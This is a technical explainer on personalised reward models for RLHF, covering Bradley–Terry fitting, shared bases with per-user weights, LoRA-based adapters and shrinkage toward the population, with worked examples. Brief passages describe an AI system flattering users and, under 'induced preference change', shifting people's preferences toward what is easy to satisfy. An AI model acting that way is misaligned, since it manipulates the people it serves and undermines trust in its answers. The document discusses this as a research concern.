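# Personalised reward models and divergence from population values

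## How a reward model learns preferences, and why one model may not fit everyone

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which is higher the more likely people are to prefer that answer. Developers of AI assistants use reward models because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an answer good, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Training a language model to produce answers with high scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a large part of what turns a program that only continues text into a usable assistant.

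RLHF usually uses one reward model for everyone. A personalised reward model has a large component shared across users and a small per-user adapter that fits the scores to one person. This is appealing because people disagree about what a good answer is. However, the shared scores also reflect safeguards meant for everyone, which personalisation could weaken, and a system that can predict what a person likes can also flatter them.

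### From comparisons to a policy

The raw material is a pile of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks one. To get from picks to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule that turns a difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer changes none of the probabilities.

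Training applies the rule in reverse, adjusting the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Because the reward model is a large neural network that takes text as input, it can then score answers that nobody has compared.

In the last step, training shifts the policy, the language model that produces the answers, toward high-reward answers, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. When β is large, even a small difference in reward shifts a lot of probability toward the higher-reward answer.

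### Seventy users and thirty users

Suppose 100 users each compare the same two answers, A and B, many times. Seventy of them choose A nine times in ten, and the other thirty choose B nine times in ten. Across all the choices, A wins with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between A and B that produces this probability is ln(0.66 / 0.34), which also happens to be about 0.66.

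Fitting a separate model to each user gives a gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about +2.2, for the seventy and about −2.2 for the thirty. The population model's gap of 0.66 describes a user who picks A about two times in three, but none of the 100 users does this. The model understates how strongly the seventy prefer A and reverses the preference of the thirty. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the population as a whole does choose A 66 percent of the time.

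The policy can make this worse. Suppose the original language model gives A and B equally often. With β = 1, the trained policy gives A 66 percent of the time. With β = 5, it gives A more than 96 percent of the time, although nearly a third of the users prefer B.

Real prompts have many possible answers, and a reward model trained on the whole population ranks them much as a vote would. Halpern and colleagues consider an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. In that case, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule tends to favour answers that almost everyone finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. Developers who fit a single reward model are therefore choosing a voting rule,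 even if they don't mean to. Some take a majority vote on each pair before training starts, which in the example removes the thirty from the data.

The population model always predicts A, so it is right 90 percent of the time for the seventy users who favour A and 10 percent of the time for the thirty who don't, or 66 percent overall. A perfect model of each user would be right 90 percent of the time for everyone. It could not do better, because each user departs from her own favourite one time in ten. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between these two overall accuracies the room for personalisation, which is 24 percentage points here. It shrinks toward zero when users mostly agree with one another or when each user's own choices are inconsistent.

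### Data that keep each person's identity

To see whether real populations contain people like the thirty, researchers need to know who made each choice. Many preference datasets do not keep this information, but two public ones do.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers. Each filled in a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations with chatbots: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to them personally, and two on something controversial where they live. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. These scores can be turned into comparisons, since someone who gives one answer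 80 and another 55 prefers the first. In the US sample, even the model that best suited the group as a whole got the highest score only 45 percent of the time when it appeared alongside three others drawn at random.

The second dataset, Community Alignment, comes from Meta. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had annotators pick the best of four answers instead of rating each one.

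| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where from | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons in total | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts with at least 10 annotators | none | 2,582 |

The 15,000 people who also appear in the Meta paper answered a separate survey and are not in the dataset. One choice among four answers yields three usable pairs, because the winner beats each of the others. There can therefore be more data per person than the table suggests. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) kept 200 English-language users of Community Alignment with at least 50 pairs each and had a median of 225 pairs per user. They had roughly a tenth as many pairs per person from PRISM.

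The variety of answers matters as well as the quantity of data, because people can reveal a preference only between answers they are shown. The Meta team gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that speaks to their faith and others a secular one, but if all the candidates are secular, people's choices cannot reveal that difference. When the team sampled sets of four answers in the ordinary way, only 15 percent of the sets, averaged across models, contained an answer that leaned toward traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60 percent. Community Alignment uses this technique but PRISM does not, so a failure to find individual preferences in PRISM may partly reflect the answers people were shown.

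### Why two people give opposite labels

The example above assumed that the thirty really want B, but real labels may not reflect what people want. Two people's records can differ because of taste, values, noise or how they use a rating scale, and not all of these differences call for a personal model.

Differences in taste are the simplest reason one reward model may not fit everyone. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found real disagreement on 39 and 24 percent of pairs. They then read samples of these pairs to identify the causes, of which a pair could have several. Length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample, and formatting in 20 and 32 percent. Vague prompts played a part in about a fifth, since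 two annotators could each reward a different sensible reading of the request. Outright errors in the answers played a part in 14 and 24 percent, so most of the disagreement was not due to carelessness. Reward models nonetheless scored many contested pairs almost as if the annotators had agreed. One that predicted helpfulness on a five-point scale put the two answers 1.57 points apart where annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart where they did not.

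Disagreements over values go deeper than disagreements over taste. PRISM's survey asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI system should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded all 1,500 replies. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of them, and every other value in less than a quarter. Participants also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted a willingness to state unpopular views. Some participants asked for guardrails and others rejected them. The coding involved judgement, and two human coders agreed only moderately, but the replies clearly varied widely. People also tend to want their values, unlike their tastes, applied to others. Someone who likes short answers rarely minds if a neighbour gets long ones, but someone who wants an assistant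 to refuse dangerous requests usually wants it to refuse the neighbour's too.

One person's ratings can also be noisy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for cases where the same participant had rated identical or nearly identical exchanges. In about 20 percent of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the same trivial exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100. Those scores seem unlikely to reflect any preference. Other cases look more like judgements formed on the spot. One rater gave a neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

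*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest with a similar result. Ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. They agreed with themselves 74 percent of the time when their first preference had been strong and 59 percent when it had been slight. If a person picks her favourite with the same probability p each time, her two judgements agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68 percent agreement implies a p of about 0.8. By this rough estimate, which ignores ties, a model that captured her preferences exactly would still mispredict about one label in five.

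Noise makes personalisation harder because random choices can look like a preference in a short record. For example, someone with no view on length might answer 19 comparisons, the PRISM median, by tossing a coin. She would have about a one in twelve chance of picking the longer answer 13 times or more, and an adapter that fits those choices without allowing for noise would then learn a preference for long answers.

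Two people can rank every answer the same way and still give different scores. One may score everything between 60 and 80, while the other uses the whole scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) models each rater with a straight line: score = α × reward + β, plus error. The slope α is how far the rater stretches the scale, and the offset β is where she starts from. Fitting a separate line to each of 1,394 PRISM raters, with some pull toward the average line, reduced the typical error in predicting their scores to 23.3 points, from 25.5 with one line for everyone. Pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model ranks the user's preferred answer higher, stayed at 68.3 percent, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two answers. Differences of this kind can be handled by rescaling the scores, and they are not evidence that anyone wants a different answer.

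### Divergence, drift and induced preference change

Divergence is the difference, at one time, between a user's reward model and the population model. It should be measured by comparing reward gaps, since only the gaps have meaning. In the example, each of the seventy has a gap of +2.2 against the population's 0.66, a divergence of about 1.5. Each of the thirty diverges by about 2.9 in the other direction. Eldagla and colleagues use the same idea in their method. They write a user's weights on a few common reward functions as a population term plus a personal deviation, so setting the deviation to zero gives back the population model.

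All 100 users diverge, and this does not indicate an error. Personal models that showed no divergence would be wrong about every user. A large divergence is a reason to look closer, since it may reflect a taste, a value, chance or an attempt to get around a safeguard, and we can't tell which from its size.

Drift is a change in a user's reward model over time that the user's considered wishes do not explain. For example, an adapter might at first favour brief answers because the user asked for them, but six months later favour answers that praise her work, which she never asked for and would not endorse if someone pointed it out. If she had instead taken up a new hobby and wanted longer answers about it, the model would have changed just as much, but that change would reflect her wishes. Distinguishing the two requires some record of what she wants other than her clicks.

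In induced preference change, the system causes the person's preferences to change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalises this by replacing a single fixed reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences. The same event can earn different rewards under different values of θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one θ to another. A system that maximises reward can therefore do so either by giving people what they want or by shifting them toward wanting what is easy to give. The second is hard to detect by checking how well a model predicts a user's choices. If months of praise have taught a user to prefer praise, an adapter that follows her preferences will predict her choices very well. Whether the adapter's change also counts as drift depends on whether she would endorse the new preference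 on reflection.

A personalised reward model therefore has to be judged on more than its accuracy. The first question is whether the adapter learns the person's preferences from a few dozen noisy choices. The second is what can go wrong if it does, both for the user and for the safeguards that other people rely on. The third is who decides how far one person's model may diverge from everyone else's.

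## How a shared reward model is adapted to one user

A few dozen noisy choices between answers are enough to estimate only a few parameters, so most designs fit very few for each user. All users share the large network that reads the prompt and the answer, and usually also a small set of scoring functions built on top of it. Each user has a short list of weights that sets how much each function counts. Some newer designs change the network itself for each user, which can capture more of the user's preferences but usually requires more data or storage.

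### One basis, many sets of weights

Several of the designs are versions of one formula:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

The prompt is x and the answer is y. A neural network summarises the two as a list of D numbers, the embedding e(x, y). V is a matrix with D rows and B columns, and each column turns the embedding into one score. These B scoring functions are the shared basis. The user's own weights, w_u, are a list of B numbers, one per score, and her reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

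The rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for every user and a column for every answer. Under the formula, every user's row is a mixture of the same B rows, so the table has a rank of at most B, which is why the model is called low-rank. Recommender systems use the same assumption to predict how someone will rate a film she hasn't seen. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Unlike the films in a catalogue, the possible answers to a prompt are practically endless, so LoRe computes the scores from the text instead of storing a column for each answer.

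The embeddings in LoRe have 4,096 numbers each, so a separate linear reward for each of 1,000 users would take about 4.1 million numbers. For a user with 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, those comparisons would have to determine 4,096 numbers. With a basis of ten functions, all users share 40,960 numbers and each user adds ten.

### Two users who disagree about caution

Suppose the basis has two functions, brevity and caution, each running from 0 to 1. Maya and Tom each compare 20 pairs of answers. In ten pairs the answers differ only in brevity, and in the other ten only in caution, each time by a full point. Maya and Tom each choose the shorter answer in seven of the ten brevity pairs. In the ten caution pairs, Maya chooses the more cautious answer nine times and Tom chooses it once.

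When two answers differ by one point on one feature, the reward gap between them is simply the weight on that feature. The Bradley–Terry model fits best when that gap equals the logarithm of the odds with which the user picked the higher-scoring answer. The brevity weight is therefore ln(7/3), or about 0.85, for both users. The caution weight is ln(9/1), or about 2.2, for Maya and −2.2 for Tom:

Maya: r = 0.85 × brevity + 2.2 × caution

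Tom: r = 0.85 × brevity − 2.2 × caution

These weights also predict choices that neither user has faced, such as one between a short, blunt answer (brevity 1, caution 0) and a long one full of warnings (brevity 0, caution 1). Maya's rewards for the two answers are 0.85 and 2.2, which gives a 21 percent probability that she picks the blunt one. Tom's are 0.85 and −2.2, which raises the probability to 95 percent.

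Now suppose that weights cannot be negative. When two answers differ only in caution, the reward gap is the caution weight, which is at least zero, so the model gives the cautious answer a probability of at least 50 percent for every user. The closest fit for Tom is a weight of zero, which treats him as indifferent even though he rejected the cautious answer nine times in ten. Reversing the feature to measure boldness would fit Tom but not Maya. A single feature with non-negative weights can describe users who value caution to different degrees, but not users with opposite preferences.

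LoRe also requires that weights not be negative, and they must sum to one. It can still represent both users because it learns the basis functions from data instead of using brevity and caution. One basis function could be Maya's whole reward and the other Tom's. Maya's weights would be (1, 0) and Tom's (0, 1), while a user with weights (0.5, 0.5) would like short answers and be indifferent to caution.

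However, every user must then be a mixture of the basis functions. If Priya cares about caution twice as much as Maya does, LoRe with this basis can only model her preferences as identical to Maya's. To cover every direction of preference over two features, it needs at least three basis functions, forming a triangle around the point of indifference, whereas with signed weights it would need only two. The constraint does let the weights be read as shares, and it prevents a handful of comparisons from producing an extreme weight.

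Bose and colleagues fit LoRe in two stages. They first take embeddings from a frozen, existing reward model and learn the basis V together with the weights of all the training users. They average the loss within each user, so that people who supplied many comparisons don't have more influence on V. They then freeze V and, for each new user, fit only the B weights that make that user's choices most probable. They choose B, between 2 and 50, by checking predictions on held-out data. In their tests, new users supplied about four comparisons each on PRISM, nine in a simulated population and 50 in a dataset of Reddit summaries.

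### Fitting a new user by logistic regression

Google DeepMind's version uses weights that can be positive or negative. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) take a small language model and replace the final layer, which would normally output one reward, with a layer that outputs several scores, called reward features. They train the network and all the raters' weights together on ordinary preference comparisons, each with an anonymous label for the person who made the choice.

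The shared model's features stay fixed for a new user. Each comparison the user makes provides the differences between the two answers' features and a record of which answer the user chose. Logistic regression then finds the feature weights that best predict these choices. This is a well-understood statistical problem with no false optima where the search can get stuck, and a phone could solve it in a moment.

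In the main tests, about 30 comparisons were enough to adapt the model to one user, and more helped only slightly. But the users were simulated. Each one liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as length or number of adverbs, and always chose accordingly. Real people contradict themselves, so adapting the model to them would probably take more than 30 comparisons.

If a user's choices are perfectly consistent, the best weight is infinite, because raising the weight always improves the fit slightly. If Maya had chosen the cautious answer all ten times, for example, her weight would be ln(10/0). A penalty on large weights prevents this, and is a simple form of shrinkage, which the next section covers.

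Barreto and colleagues also analyse how a developer should collect the comparisons from which the shared features are learned. Suppose m raters each supply n comparisons. Their bound on the gap between the error measured in training and the error across the whole population shrinks roughly in line with

√[(variation within raters / n + variation between raters) / m]

Asking each rater for more comparisons reduces only the first kind of variation. Even unlimited data from the same 20 people would leave some uncertainty about everyone else, which only more raters can remove. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person. But one comparison provides almost no information about that person's own weights, so a developer who wants to learn how people differ has to use fewer raters and collect more comparisons from each.

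A user's weights apply to every prompt. Tom's ten choices about caution may all have been about recipes, but his weight of −2.2 also lowers the reward of a cautious answer about medicine doses, unless the basis has separate functions for the two kinds of caution. Barreto and colleagues point out that a developer can add hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality. The developer could then fix the weights on those features for everyone and let users set only the rest.

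### Choosing which questions to ask

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same signed form. To learn a new user's tastes, they ask her to answer comparisons, choosing each one according to what her earlier answers left unclear.

Their method keeps a running total, H, of the evidence about the user's weights. It starts with a small amount β in every direction and grows with each answered question:

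H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, d is the difference in features between the two answers, and p is the predicted probability that the user picks the first. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, because a choice provides more information about the weights when it is hard to predict. The uncertainty about a possible new question is √(dᵀH⁻¹d), which is high when there is little evidence about the weights in the direction of d.

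Suppose Maya has answered her ten brevity questions and none about caution, and β is 1. H has grown to about 3.3 in the brevity direction but is still 1 in the caution direction. For a one-point difference, the uncertainty is therefore about 0.55 for brevity and 1 for caution, so the next question should be about caution. Shenfeld and colleagues have a language model write two answers that differ as much as possible in the uncertain direction, rather than picking the question from a fixed list. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. However, no question can reveal a preference that the basis leaves out.

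Learning the basis is harder than fitting a user to it, because V and the weights multiply each other and training has to find both at once. Doubling every number in V and halving every weight leaves the rewards unchanged, and so does any other reversible mixing of the basis functions if the weights are adjusted to compensate. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training from a random start gave unstable results, so they start from a standard decomposition of the table of users and choices and add a penalty that keeps the weights small.

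The decomposition works only if several people have judged the same pairs of answers, and PRISM has almost no such overlap. The team added judgements from language models role-playing PRISM's users, about 50 per prompt, so their results on that dataset mostly describe simulated people. With 40 answers from each new user, using more than six basis functions brought little further gain.

Many combinations of the shared basis V and user weights give the same rewards, so a weight of 0.8 means nothing without its basis. Two users' weights are comparable only if they were fitted to the same basis. A developer who retrains the basis therefore has to refit every user's weights, which requires keeping their old comparisons or asking for new ones.

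### Giving each user a slightly different network

With a fixed basis, the network processes text the same way for every user. If a user cares about something that none of the basis functions measures, no weighting of them will capture it. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adjusting weights inside the network for each user.

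They build on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adjust a large model cheaply, which is a different technique from LoRe despite the similar name. LoRA freezes a matrix M of the network's weights and adds the product of two thin matrices. If M has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting Liu and colleagues use, each of the thin matrices holds only 131,072. They share one of the two across users and give each user her own version of the other:

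M_u = M + S P_u

The personal matrix P_u reduces the layer's input to 32 numbers, and the shared matrix S expands them again. Users can therefore differ in which features the network extracts from the text, whereas in LoRe they differ only in how much each shared score counts. Liu and colleagues also tried sharing the first matrix and personalising the second, but found this less accurate.

Sharing saves less here than it does in LoRe. Five users need about 790,000 numbers for each adjusted matrix, compared with about 1.3 million without sharing. For a square matrix, the saving can never exceed half, however many users there are, because each user still needs a personal half. The theoretical estimate of how much data each user must supply follows the same pattern. It grows with k(d₁/N + d₂) for rank k, N users and a matrix of d₁ rows and d₂ columns. The N users divide the data requirement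 for the shared half between them, but each must supply all the data for their own personal half.

Liu and colleagues trained on 5,373 comparisons from each of the five most prolific annotators of the Reddit summaries, which is a lot to ask of one person. They tested on new comparisons by the same five. Freezing S and training only P_u could in principle fit the model to a new user, but they did not test this.

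Storage also grows. One of their two base models, Llama-3 8B, has 32 layers, and they adjust two matrices in each. By a rough count, the user-specific half of these adjustments comes to 8.4 million numbers, or about 17 megabytes per user. A million users would need about 17 terabytes, while storing ten LoRe weights per user would take 40 megabytes in total.

### Inferring the user from past choices

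All these methods run a fresh optimisation for each new user. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a second network do the work instead. In the account that Bose and colleagues give, this network, the encoder, takes the user's comparisons and outputs a list of numbers, z_u, that stands for her preferences. The reward network then uses both the embedding and this hidden variable:

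r_u(x, y) = R(e(x, y), z_u)

Developers train the encoder and the reward network together without specifying what the numbers in z_u mean, so z_u comes to hold whatever helps predict the user's choices. The method is called variational because the encoder outputs a range of plausible values instead of a single one, and training draws from this range at random. This randomness trains the reward network to give sensible rewards for values near those used in training, so a new user's z_u is less likely to produce nonsensical rewards.

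Because R can be any function, the hidden variable can express more than a list of fixed weights. Tom's, for example, could lead R to penalise warnings in recipes but reward them in medical answers. The encoder is fixed after training, however, so extra comparisons help only if it has learned to use them. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the method did well with ten answers from a new user and no better with 20. In some cases the reward network also learns to ignore z_u, a failure called collapse, which the next section explains.

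Meta reward modelling, which Cai and colleagues proposed in 2026, fits a few weights to each user by optimisation and also trains the starting point for that fitting. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes it as a rival method: each user's reward is a combination of shared reward functions, and fitting begins from a "meta-learned initialization". In meta-learning generally, training simulates adapting to new users. It takes a few comparisons from a training user, adjusts the weights by a step or so, checks the result on that user's other comparisons, and then changes the starting point so that the same adjustment would have worked better.

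In the example, a sensible starting point is (0.85, 0), because Maya and Tom agree about brevity and their views on caution cancel out. Suppose each then answers four questions about caution, and Maya always picks the cautious answer while Tom never does. At the starting point, the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5, so each answer contributes 0.5 to the gradient for the caution weight, in the direction of the user's choice. The four contributions add up to 2, so a single step with a step size of 0.5 moves Maya's caution weight to +1 and Tom's to −1. Neither has to answer any questions about brevity.

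A more direct approach is to put the user's past comparisons into the reward model's prompt, labelled as chosen and rejected, and have the model infer the user's preferences from them. To test whether reward models trained this way use the labels, Wang and colleagues swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the history, which should reverse the user's preference between two new answers. Only 14 percent of the initially correct predictions changed. Removing the history sharply lowered accuracy on the training data, so the models were using the text of the examples but mostly ignoring which answer the user had preferred.

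Their alternative, published in September 2026, is a form of test-time training, in which a model changes some of its own weights while in use. The weights it changes are called fast weights. For each past comparison, the method records the network's internal activity at the last token of the chosen answer, k⁺, and of the rejected answer, k⁻. It then updates a matrix W inside the network:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

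Here η is a step size, and v is a direction derived from the reward model's final layer, which turns internal activity into a score. When the model scores a new answer with activity k, the update adds η v times the overlap between k and (k⁺ − k⁻). In the simplest case, this raises the reward for answers that resemble what the user chose and lowers it for those that resemble what she rejected.

If the internal activity recorded only brevity and caution, Maya's four choices would add up to (0, 4) and Tom's to (0, −4), so their adjustments would be equal and opposite. Wang and colleagues prove that this symmetry holds exactly in a simplified one-layer model. In their full models, swapping the labels changed 78 percent of the initially correct predictions.

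The update is a direct calculation, with no search for the best weights. Scoring was about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as with the comparisons in the prompt, and six to ten times as fast as with ordinary fine-tuning for each user. Every comparison changes W along the same direction v, so a developer needs to store only one combined vector per adjusted layer. However, that vector is a plain sum, so a choice from last year counts as much as one from today.

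All the evidence for this method comes from simulated users and models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Two of the three benchmarks contain only two or four kinds of user, and the same kinds appear in training and testing. Four comparisons may be enough to recognise which of two known types a person is, but learning the preferences of someone unlike anyone in the training data is much harder.

The table shows what a developer has to store for each user and how many comparisons the tests used.

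| Design | Stored for each user | How a user is fitted | Comparisons per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 2 to 50 non-negative weights | Optimisation of the weights | About 4 to 50 |
| Reward features | Signed weights, often 32 | Logistic regression | About 10 to 50 |
| Reward factorisation | Signed weights, about 6 | Logistic regression on chosen questions | About 5 to 40 |
| Shared LoRA | Millions of network weights | Training part of the network | 5,373 |
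| Variational preference learning | A hidden variable, 512 numbers in Bose and colleagues' tests | One pass through the encoder | About 4 to 50 |
| Meta reward modelling | A small set of weights | Optimisation from a trained starting point | 4 |
| Test-time training | One vector per adjusted layer | One pass through the network | 4 |

### From a personal reward to personal answers

A fitted reward model only scores answers. For the user to notice any difference, the scores have to affect what the language model writes.

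The most thorough way is to train a separate policy for each user. Liu and colleagues' algorithm ends with a round of reinforcement learning per person. It includes a cautious variant that maximises the lowest reward consistent with the user's data, so that the policy doesn't exploit rewards the model has overestimated. However, their experiments measure only how well the reward models predict choices. Training a policy for each user is very expensive for a service with millions of users, and every change in someone's preferences requires more training.

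If the reward is a weighted sum, a developer can instead train one policy for each basis function and mix the policies when a user asks a question. Bose and colleagues suggest this for LoRe. As the previous section explained, training ideally multiplies the old probability of an answer by e^(βr). If r is a weighted sum of basis rewards, this factor splits into a product, and with weights that sum to one the personal policy becomes

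π_u(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂ × …

where π₁, π₂ and so on are the policies for the basis functions. Suppose the first policy gives a cautious answer 90 percent of the time and a bold one 10 percent, and the second does the opposite. For a user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the odds of a cautious answer are 9^0.75 × (1/9)^0.25 = 3, so she gets one 75 percent of the time. The developer trains and stores B policies however many users there are. The formula is exact for whole answers, but language models write one token at a time, and mixing their predictions at each token only approximates it.

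Reward-guided decoding needs only one language model. At each step the model proposes next tokens, and a second model estimates the reward that the finished answer would earn after each of them. The system then favours tokens with high estimates. When the reward is a weighted sum of basis functions, its expected value is the same weighted sum of their expected values, so one set of estimates, one for each basis function, can serve every user. Shenfeld and colleagues used this approach on PRISM with a 7-billion-parameter model. The method doesn't change the language model's weights, but it adds computation to every token.

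The simplest method is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n complete answers and the system shows the user the one with the highest personal reward. Barreto and colleagues had two language models write 20 answers each to the same prompt, then compared the top-scoring answer under a reward model fitted on 30 comparisons with the top-scoring answer under a population model. The simulated users preferred the personalised model's top answer more often, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates.

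Best-of-n can only pick from the answers the language model generates. If the model writes a bold answer to Tom's question 5 percent of the time, four attempts have a 19 percent chance of including one and 40 attempts have an 87 percent chance. If the model never writes one, Tom's weights can't select one. A developer can use this limit deliberately, because choosing among answers from a well-behaved model is a milder intervention than training a new model to please Tom.

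Shenfeld and colleagues tested the whole method, from comparisons to personalised answers, with 28 volunteers. Each judged 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights, and the other 15 pairs each contained GPT-4o's default answer and a version personalised for that volunteer. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 57 to 77 percent), even though the basis came from simulated users with simple traits, such as a liking for short or long answers.

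The volunteers did not compare their own version with one made for someone else or one tuned to the average person. Some of the 67 percent may therefore reflect changes that most people would have liked.

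## How far a user's model is pulled toward the population

When a user has made only a few comparisons, chance patterns in them can look like preferences, so most designs also use data from other users. They start from what people in general want and move toward the individual as she makes more comparisons. Statisticians call this pull toward the population "shrinkage". The stronger it is, the less a user's model can diverge from the population model. Under full shrinkage everyone gets the population model, while a model with no shrinkage fits even the chance patterns in its user's comparisons.

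### Weighing one user against everyone else

The standard rule, called empirical Bayes, is a weighted average:

estimate = ω × own + (1 − ω) × population, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here "own" is the estimate from the user's comparisons alone, for example of how much she values caution, and "population" is the average across users. τ² is the variance of users' true values around that average. V is the variance of the user's own estimate, which is how much it would vary if she answered fresh sets of comparisons.

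Suppose τ² is 0.25 and V is 5/n after n comparisons. This V is realistic for the Bradley–Terry model. When two answers differ by one point on a feature, each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the evidence, which is 0.2 if the user picks her favourite about 72 percent of the time. Then ω is n/(n + 20), so the population average counts for as much as 20 of the user's own comparisons.

For a user drawn at random, the expected squared error is ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ². The first term comes from noise in her choices and the second from treating her as average. The formula for ω minimises their sum.

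| Comparisons | ω | Error of own estimate | Error of population average | Error of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

At five comparisons, relying on the user's own choices is four times worse than ignoring them, but the blend still beats both.

The rule is "empirical" because the developer estimates τ² and the population average from the users' data. The variance of the users' individual estimates overstates τ² because it includes noise, so the developer subtracts the average V. If the result is negative, the developer sets τ² to zero and every user gets the population average.

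### A test on 1,394 raters

Raj used PEBS to fit a line to each PRISM rater's scores. The method applies this rule to shrink the line's slope and offset separately toward the population's. Offsets varied between raters with a standard deviation of about 11 points, while individual scores missed the line by about 23.5 points. With these values, the formula gives an ω of one half for the offset after only about five ratings.

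Shrinkage cut the prediction error by 8.58 percent compared with a single population line for all 1,394 raters. Giving each rater her own line without shrinkage cut it by 7.02 percent. The difference matters most for raters with few ratings. Unshrunk lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the population line, while shrunk lines predicted better than it from five ratings. Near three ratings, even the shrunk lines did worse than the population line. The right ω should never do worse on average, so the method probably estimates V poorly when a rater has so few ratings.

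Most of the gain came from learning each person's offset, which is how generously they mark. Shrinking only the offsets gave a 7.46 percent improvement, while shrinking only the slopes gave 0.74 percent. Much of the improvement from offsets remained even when Raj scrambled the rewards, so that part didn't depend on knowing which answers anyone liked.

This is also why PEBS left pair accuracy unchanged. Subtracting a rater's scores for two answers removes her offset and leaves α(r(A) − r(B)), which has the same sign as r(A) − r(B) when the slope α is positive. One rater's slope was negative, so the proof does not cover her, but the measured accuracy was still the same. PEBS can still change the size of a reward gap, which matters in training.

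Raj also reports a separate test in which the error rose by 171 percent with a reward model built on Llama-3-8B and by 110 percent with one built on Yi-1.5-34B. Mistral-Small-22B showed no clear effect, and Phi-3-medium improved by 42 percent. The "raters" in this test were five attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, on which annotators had scored each answer. The two failing models had been trained to score only coherence, and their predictions fell in a narrow range, which left little variation for fitting a line. With real raters, the method helped on all three base models that Raj tried, including a smaller Llama. The failures are therefore better evidence about poorly trained reward models than about differences between people.

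### The same pull in other forms

Many personalised reward models apply this rule through a penalty. The developer writes a user's weight as the population average plus a deviation b, and adds γb² to the training loss. In the simplest case, the total loss is lowest when b equals ω times the gap between the user's own estimate and the average, with τ² = 1/(2γ), so using a heavy penalty is equivalent to assuming that people differ very little.

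Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, used such a penalty to predict which of two generated images a person would choose. They tested it on 631 real users, each with at least 11 comparisons for training and 50 for testing. Personal weights on 50 visual dimensions predicted 77.1 percent of the test choices, compared with 69.5 percent for one shared set of weights. Accuracy was highest with a moderate penalty. For text, Eldagla and colleagues penalise the population part of the model and each user's deviations from it separately. With five comparisons per new user, the deviations still fitted noise and lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

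A penalty automatically weakens relative to the data as a user provides more comparisons, but only if the training loss sums them. If the loss averages them, the penalty stays just as strong however many she provides. The penalty that Shenfeld and colleagues use pulls a user's weights toward zero, so a user with little data gets a model with a weaker version of her own preferences rather than the average person's.

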